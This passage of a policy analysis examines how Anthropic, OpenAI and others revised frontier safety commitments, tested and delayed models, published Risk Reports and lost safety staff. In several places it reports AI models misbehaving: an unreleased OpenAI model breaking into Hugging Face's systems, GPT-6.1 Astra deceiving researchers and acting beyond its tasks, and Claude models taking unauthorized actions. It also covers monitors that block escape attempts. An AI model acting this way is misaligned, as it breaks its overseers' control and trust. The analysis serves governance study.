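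Anthropic also changed its rule on AI that can do AI research. Under the second version, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

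Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, a test Anthropic had previously used for the next level up. Anthropic had already begun writing a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, so it continued to examine the problem. But it no longer had to make the case at the old threshold, which its models were about to reach.

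### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Another reason was that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

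The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic's example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable government hackers from stealing a model. The research organization RAND, which defined the standard as Security Level 5, considers meeting it "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals could not meet an impossible standard either, so that example does not by itself show that competition was the problem. Such a company could wait, though, as the old policy required Anthropic to do. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when other developers would carry on. Anthropic argued in the policy that if it paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund call this a collective action problem and think it is real.

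Here a developer states in its own policy that it is giving up a safety commitment because its rivals have not made the same one. This is more direct evidence that competition erodes safety work than anything in the testing center's record. Politics also played a part, because a law binding every developer would have removed the disadvantage of keeping the commitment alone. But the developer has an interest in giving this explanation, since a company that wanted to drop an inconvenient promise for other reasons would also prefer to blame competition.

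### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are modest. For models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections. A new category, high-stakes sabotage, covers models that could manipulate how their successors are trained or used. For models that reach that threshold, Anthropic will describe their abilities and how it monitors them. For models that reach the automated research threshold, it will pursue the relevant goals in a published plan.

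The industry list is much more demanding. At certain thresholds, including the one for automated research, developers should provide a "strong argument" that the model does not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. They should also reach RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had treated some of these measures as its own obligations, but it now says it will "strive to advance" them.

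Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do. It will also adopt them if it has a clear lead, because it can then spend time on safety without falling behind. If rivals are close and have weaker safeguards, which is when competitive pressure is greatest, Anthropic has promised only the first list.

| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the developer may or will do |
|---|---|---|
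| Anthropic, September 2023 | Threaten an imminent global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements but must stay above the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Adopt stronger safeguards, or fall clearly behind | Will adopt stronger safeguards |

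The last two Anthropic versions both tie a developer's safeguards to its competitors', but they start from different points, which can change the outcome. Suppose two developers each choose between strong and basic safeguards. Under the 2024 rule, each starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them if the other's are weaker. If both follow this rule, neither has grounds to weaken its safeguards. Under the 2026 rule, each starts with basic safeguards and strengthens them if the other does. If both follow that rule and neither has a clear lead, both can keep basic safeguards indefinitely while waiting for the other to move.

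The difference between the two rules shrinks if one developer has basic safeguards and will not change, because either rule then lets the other developer stay at the basic level. Anthropic could reasonably say that it faces this situation. But its policy is also a model for other companies, and it is a poor model because it leads everyone to wait.

Anthropic did add one clause that could strengthen its safeguards. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This puts Amodei's "race to the top" in writing, but the cost condition limits it because the safeguards most likely to differ between companies are expensive.

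### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to disclose more. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models it thinks pose significant additional risk. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. A Risk Report must also estimate the overall risk and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer does this in a structured way.

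Anthropic may conclude in such a report that the overall risk is too high and release the model anyway, because the release adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This added danger is called marginal risk, and judging releases by it can mislead when many companies do so. If ten developers each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own share small, but together they add about five points. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring the report to also cover overall risk. When a decision rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the board.

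Anthropic at first required little outside review of its reports. An independent reviewer had to examine a report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the public version. A highly capable model is one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. None of Anthropic's models required such a review in February 2026, though the company said it was already running pilots. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, and many employees can read the unredacted reports. Employees who know that a published claim is wrong can report it anonymously.

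The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic wants to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees or models. The goals are not binding, but the company will grade its own progress in public.

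One of Anthropic's first goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, and it announced within six weeks that it had done so. Meeting this goal only required starting the projects, which is much easier than making a model hard to steal. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should give outsiders more to check.

Anthropic has also changed how it decides whether to stop. Under the old policy, the company had to ask whether a model had crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, but now it weighs each case. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A detailed argument can be more accurate than a threshold written years earlier, but outsiders have more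 trouble seeing when it has failed.

### Later versions and other companies

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and the most important changes strengthened oversight. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the new research threshold refers to the overall rate of progress in AI, not researchers' productivity. This sets a higher bar, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' output might speed it up by much less than a factor of two. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

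Version 3.2, which followed four weeks later, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. This addresses part of the weakness in version 3.0, because a review no longer depends only on the two narrow conditions. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and changed how Anthropic reports on individual models between its regular reports.

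Google DeepMind had taken a similar position before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards to all developers and warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its framework of the same month, Meta considered whether a model would uniquely enable an attack, so a danger that other companies' models had already created might not count.

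OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its own 2025 criteria but chose a stricter baseline. OpenAI asks whether a harm would be possible with the tools available in about 2021, without frontier AI. New models from rivals don't change that baseline, so OpenAI cannot stop tracking a danger just because competitors have made it common, though it can still change its safeguards in response to competition.

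Promises to halt development were once a standard part of these documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes conditions for halting development as one of the policies' features. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adopting its Risk Reports.

### Candor or retreat

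Critics say companies made promises when they were easy to keep and withdrew them when keeping them became difficult. The dates partly support this view. Anthropic narrowed its security standard the same month it took effect, and removed a threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having reached it. It also said openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

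Not every commitment fits this pattern. Anthropic implemented ASL-3 when it came due, at a cost the company calls reasonable, and kept it in version 3.0. The critics' account fits requirements that would have stopped Anthropic's work altogether better than those it could meet by spending money.

Anthropic argues that an honest policy is better than an impressive one. Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to agree. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the footnote to escape it, which would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

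The old pledge was weaker than it looked, but much of the misunderstanding was Anthropic's own doing. It advertised the pledge prominently, put the exception in a footnote and did not correct people who thought the promise was binding. If Anthropic had been as candid in 2024 as it was in 2026, it would have prevented the problem. Candor also doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in exchange for the old pledge. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have put Anthropic behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't excuse leaving them out.

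Another argument for the change is that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could stop a company's most valuable project, its leaders had a strong reason to find that it had not. Removing the automatic penalty should make accurate findings more likely, but it also means that a finding of serious danger no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic's supporters also point out, correctly, that it did not lower any existing safeguard, which rebuts the charge that it made its current models less safe. But the pledge was about future models. If a model becomes much better at designing pathogens while the guaranteed protections stay at ASL-3, those protections are weaker relative to the danger.

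The deepest disagreement is over whether Anthropic's place at the frontier makes AI safer. If it does, a pause that hands the lead to a careless company could be worse than no pause. But the same reasoning would justify dropping almost any expensive safeguard as long as one careless rival remained. Anthropic's only firm stopping point is its list of unilateral commitments, which it can also rewrite. Williams and Freund add that companies convinced only collective action can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation. OpenAI has reached a similar diagnosis. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for frontier companies to act together and for governments to change those companies' incentives, so that safety can keep pace with capabilities.

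### Where the documents stop being a guide

Comparing versions of a company's safety policy shows whether the company has loosened or tightened its own rules, but its conduct can still fall short of them. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Such a test can miss a dangerous ability even if the company runs it on time and files the report. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and outsiders know about them only because it published the review.

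Danger can also come from activities that the policy barely covers. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. For models with High capability in cyberattacks, the 2025 framework required safeguards against misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment", which does not necessarily include testing. Someone checking that spring whether OpenAI had followed the framework could therefore have found no violation and missed the problem.

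Companies also sometimes do more than they promised. After the breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools, before it had written the rule into its framework. Anthropic paused releases in November 2026, about nine months after it withdrew its pledge to pause.

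## How companies tested models and decided on releases

How a developer handles a finished model shows more about whether its safety work has any effect than its policy does. Companies' record on this has been mixed since 2025. They released some models after short tests or before publishing the usual safety documents. They also held back models they could have sold, mostly in 2026.

### From months of testing to days

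The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Eight people who knew the process told the paper that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. Some testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, got less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

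OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He may have been right about the standard tests, but a tester with a week will probably miss a flaw that takes two months of open-ended probing to find.

The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. That is a better explanation than politics, though the evidence comes mostly from anonymous insiders. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order three months earlier, and that order had required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. But the Washington Post had described a similar rush in 2024, when OpenAI squeezed a set of tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Biden's order was still in force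 then, so the change of government cannot explain that episode.

### Late documents and public scorecards

Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

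A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, and GPT-4.1 was probably not much more dangerous than the models OpenAI already sold. But companies decide for themselves which models count as "experimental" or "frontier", so a developer in a hurry can skip a document without breaking its own rules.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, including to test models before release and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper broke the promises into specific items and gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average company got just over half the points. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

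The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people.

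These scores measure disclosure better than they measure safety. A zero for protecting weights may mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security and keeps the details secret to protect it. OpenAI got the highest score from Wang and colleagues in the same year that its testers complained that they had only days to test models. Someone could also score a company highly without knowing whether its safety staff had ever objected to a launch, or what happened if they did. That information is available only for a few releases.

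### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), Gangwar summarized press reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

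The decision set OpenAI back by roughly a month. Gangwar wrote that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks that a model handles without human help, which is where developers were competing hardest. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, followed by two smaller models, so it still had new products to sell, and it remained free to keep training models during the delay. Its main rival, Anthropic, released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about a week before OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra.

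This is still good evidence that a safety test can stop a launch at a company under intense competitive pressure. A safety team that existed only on paper would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a flagship product. The case is weaker evidence about the most serious risks, because a model that lies to its users and opens apps without permission is also a bad product. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix those faults, just as reactor owners have one to prevent breakdowns. Stopping a launch over a danger that didn't bother paying customers would be harder.

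### Mythos: selected users first

Anthropic's Mythos models come closer to that harder test. They were valuable to customers, and the main worry was that criminals might use them for hacking. Anthropic first released Mythos only to selected organizations and did not open models of this class to the general public until June 2026. The delay gave defenders some time to repair software before attackers could use the same abilities.

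Anthropic made this decision itself and gave up months of general sales. It now sells each such model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos directly.

The safeguards also made Fable 5.1 less useful to some customers after the launch. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. It chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. The new classifiers made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still intervened more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. A biologist whose harmless question Fable refuses may well take it to a competitor.

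Limited release has since spread. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to select partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei's race to the top predicts such imitation, but OpenAI may have adopted the practice independently, because its own models were also becoming dangerously good at hacking and the government had begun asking for early access in June. Staged release is also relatively cheap to copy, because a developer can still earn money from its partners while telling everyone else that a better model is coming.

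### Three delays in one essay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several separate delays with different effects, and news coverage sometimes treated them as one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a halt to general releases. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) led with a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data.

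| What Anthropic delayed | Its reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough | Sales of existing models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |
| Pretraining of the next model, from November to January | Better protection of weights and better alignment | Research on future models |

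*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delays to release and internal use "costly", but the quoted passage gives no figure. He said the release pause had pushed back some launches and would last until the classifiers improved. Anthropic could also extend the training delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress.

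The staff transfers are easier to measure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The transfers suggest that Anthropic was not merely protecting its image, because those people are hard to replace and it could have announced a delay without moving them.

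The timing reduced the commercial cost of the pause. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company had put its best public model on general sale only three weeks earlier, at a lower price than the previous version, so it did not have to sell an outdated product while it waited. Investors didn't seem worried either. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have thought a six-week delay too short to matter. One morning's trading is too little evidence to show which, but the rise does count against the idea that investors always punish a developer for slowing down.

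Amodei said no particular incident had caused the training delay. Nothing he said suggests that a regulator or the company's written policy required it, so Anthropic's leaders could presumably end it at any time. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reported. Concern about the company's reputation may therefore have contributed to the delay. That would fit the optimistic theory, in which outsiders' opinions push a company toward safety, but the delay would then depend on those outsiders continuing to pay attention.

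### How rivals responded to one another

In a June 2026 post described by Quartz (2026), Anthropic repeated its argument against stopping alone. It wrote that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. It also pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. That week, OpenAI instead said that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

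Both companies then slowed parts of their work without waiting for a treaty or a law. OpenAI paused some of its Astra training in August. By the start of September, Anthropic had disclosed a partial training pause after Claude models took unauthorized actions. Axios reported that these models had been running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

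The exit criteria are a good sign, because they made the return to product work depend on a result instead of a date. The sequence also looks a little like the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as it sees the other doing so, but both companies had just had alarming incidents, which gave each a reason to slow down whatever the other did. Neither stopped altogether, as Axios noted, and both released stronger models that autumn.

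It is too early to judge how rivals will respond to the November pause. Johnson thought that Amodei meant it to nudge other companies into calling for a larger halt, and that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it. If Johnson is right, the pause may not last long unless other companies support a larger halt.

### What continues while a release waits

Holding back a product protects the public from people who would misuse it. It does much less to prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from causing damage inside the company, because the model still exists. It also may not slow the race at all, since a company with fewer customers to serve could put more of its computing power into research, and it can use the unreleased model to help build the next one.

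The delay to pretraining should do more, but perhaps not much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model somewhat underestimated the effect. The estimate is low because the delay holds up one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown.

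Research can make up for lost time. Suppose, as a simplification, that better methods double the efficiency of training every six months. A company that starts a run six weeks late can then use methods about 17% more efficient, so a run that would have taken 100 days takes about 85. This recovers about 15 of the 42 days lost. The company can recover more by improving its existing models while it waits.

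Anthropic is also trying out a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Lifland expected this rule to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up, because the wait recurs with each new model. In his median estimate, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

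Critics found 14 days far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. That delay would greatly help a team that needs a month to finish a better monitoring system, but would barely help one that needs several years to solve alignment.

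Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was less flattering, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. The November decisions fit both descriptions, since they required more of Anthropic than a public statement would have, but the company was still trying to stay at the front.

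Models can do harm before release, so controls on internal use matter as much as launch dates. These controls are especially important because many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly consider their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and automatically pause the activity if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that watches a model as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. An outside test later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since expanded that monitoring.

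### What the August Risk Report changed

Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports when it dropped its pledge to pause, so these reports now have to serve part of the pledge's purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is a serious analysis. Its section on misaligned models presents an argument with eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the company would probably catch many kinds of harmful behavior in time. It also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

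The analysis led Anthropic in September to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card released with Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It therefore released a more capable model after recording that the risk, or at least its own uncertainty, had gone up. That may have been reasonable if the risk was still low. But no rating automatically blocks a release under the current policy, so outsiders don't know how high the rating would have to be before Anthropic withheld a model.

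Anthropic got outside reviews even though the first version of its policy on Risk Reports would seldom have required them. The evaluation organization METR examined two parts of the August report. In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The right of veto still weakens the review, because readers would not have learned of a verdict that Anthropic suppressed.

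METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. It saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold.

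This second review came out on November 5. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and it released Fable 5.2 four days later. An outside review published months after the models it covers can correct the public record and influence later decisions, but it can't affect the decision to use those models. With new versions appearing every couple of months, reviewers would have to finish in weeks to influence a launch.

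### Has AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

The threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarized the two conditions for crossing it under the version of the policy that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

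Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

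Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so it would be unfair to call the statement false. But the company left out how close the estimate was to the threshold of two, which was what outsiders most needed to know. The estimate was 1.97 with a wide margin of error, so the chance that the true value was above two was not far from 50%.

By October the figures had, if anything, gone up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment,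 concluded from the published results that Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic disagreed when it released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, deciding that the model did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the company's other main risk judgments on the model but objected strongly to this one.

There is some room for disagreement about whether the threshold has been met. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but the threshold concerns overall capabilities, which may be improving more slowly. The second condition could also mean either that AI is the main reason for the doubling or that AI alone doubled the speed. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, only the first reading is satisfied, because progress would have been 1.4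 times as fast without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.43. However, AI may already have been helping in the months METR used for comparison, in which case the true acceleration is larger than METR's estimate.

A finding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would only have committed the company to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals, as Williams and Freund explained, and Anthropic was already pursuing them. That commitment would not have stopped a release or a training run, or required a new safeguard by a certain date. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic avoided the finding to keep a product on schedule, though it might have feared bad publicity. It also means that the threshold, which Anthropic had once linked to a full safety argument, now had little effect on its decisions.

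Readers can't settle the dispute themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason is partly about safety, since a list of its best research methods would help everyone go faster. But competition also made the safety work less open, because a company without rivals would have had no such reason to hide the evidence.

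### Goals met, moved and retired

Anthropic's Roadmap has produced more visible results than the threshold. The company keeps a public record of its progress, which it updated on October 19 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attack its own systems better than outside bug hunters do | Completed ahead of the January 2027 target |
| Build prototypes of extreme security measures | Deadline moved from May to September, then broadly achieved |
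| Study how data retention could improve safeguards | Internal report finished in March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Completed in July |
| Check that training and behavior match Claude's constitution | Partly achieved, then retired |

Anthropic had run bounty programs that paid outsiders to find ways around its classifiers against biological weapons. It then had an automated system try the same eight questions against the same three generations of classifiers, 24 contests in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied the other. It took one or two days each time, while the bounty programs took weeks or months.

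Anthropic both designed this test and judged the result, and it tried the system only on biological weapons. As of October, it had not published the fuller account it had promised. Even so, the numbers are specific enough for outsiders to question. If a search for weaknesses takes two days, a developer can run one before every launch with little delay, which could reduce the conflict between speed and safety. But the November pause shows that finding weaknesses is not enough if the classifiers are inadequate.

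Anthropic seems to have delayed the security prototypes for other security work, not as a concession to product teams. It said in May that it was moving people to more urgent security improvements. When it finished the prototypes, it admitted that it had not concentrated on the matching physical security. It had also become skeptical that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The company was making progress, but possibly too slowly to be ready by then.

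Anthropic's handling of its alignment goal is more worrying. Part of the goal was to check a sample of the training data and rewards against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. It repeated the check once and again found nothing. The company also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.

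Dropping a check that finds nothing can be a sensible use of scarce staff, or it can repeat NASA's mistake with the shuttle, where a long run of good results made safety work look unnecessary. Anthropic gave its reasons in public and kept its other reviews, which is evidence for the first interpretation. But it retired the goal without replacing it, so in late October its Roadmap had dated targets for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

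## Safety staff who left and what they said

Companies choose what goes into their roadmaps and system cards, so former employees are among the few sources on what happens when safety staff object. Since 2024 OpenAI has closed three safety-related teams and put its remaining safety teams under its research leadership. Well-known researchers have also left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but only some blamed competition.

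| Date | Who left | Main reasons given in public | What they said about competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety came second to products; too little computing power | Blamed products, not rivals |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Freedom to publish; independence | Warned against racing autocratic countries |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Pressure to set values aside; global crises | Nothing specific |
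| February 2026 | Jimmy Ba, xAI | None | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | None | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | The race to superintelligence | His main reason |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | A careless culture | Criticized the rush from launch to launch |

### Superalignment and its 20% of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, in under four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of its computing power, which Lawfare called no trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

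Sutskever later started a company, Safe Superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's public complaint that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to new products. Leike also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised 20%.

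If that is right, this is one of the clearest cases of erosion at any developer, because the team kept its name and its public promise but went without computing power, the main thing it needed. Outsiders can't check the figure because companies don't disclose how they allocate computing power, but Leike's account and the later reporting agree.

Deregulation and budget cuts can't explain the shortfall. Biden was still president, and OpenAI was growing fast, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later. It used its resources for other things. Competition is a plausible reason, because chips running safety experiments can't also serve customers or train the next product. But Leike's complaint was about products, and a company without rivals would also want to sell more of them.

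OpenAI's leaders may have thought the danger was remote. Leike had disagreed with them before he left, according to Fortune (2025), and some prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, considered fears of superintelligence overblown. On that view, moving the computing power elsewhere was a sensible correction. However, withdrawing the pledge would have been more honest, since people outside OpenAI were still counting on it.

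### Two teams whose work moved elsewhere

Brundage led OpenAI's work on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When he resigned in October 2024, after six years, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this.

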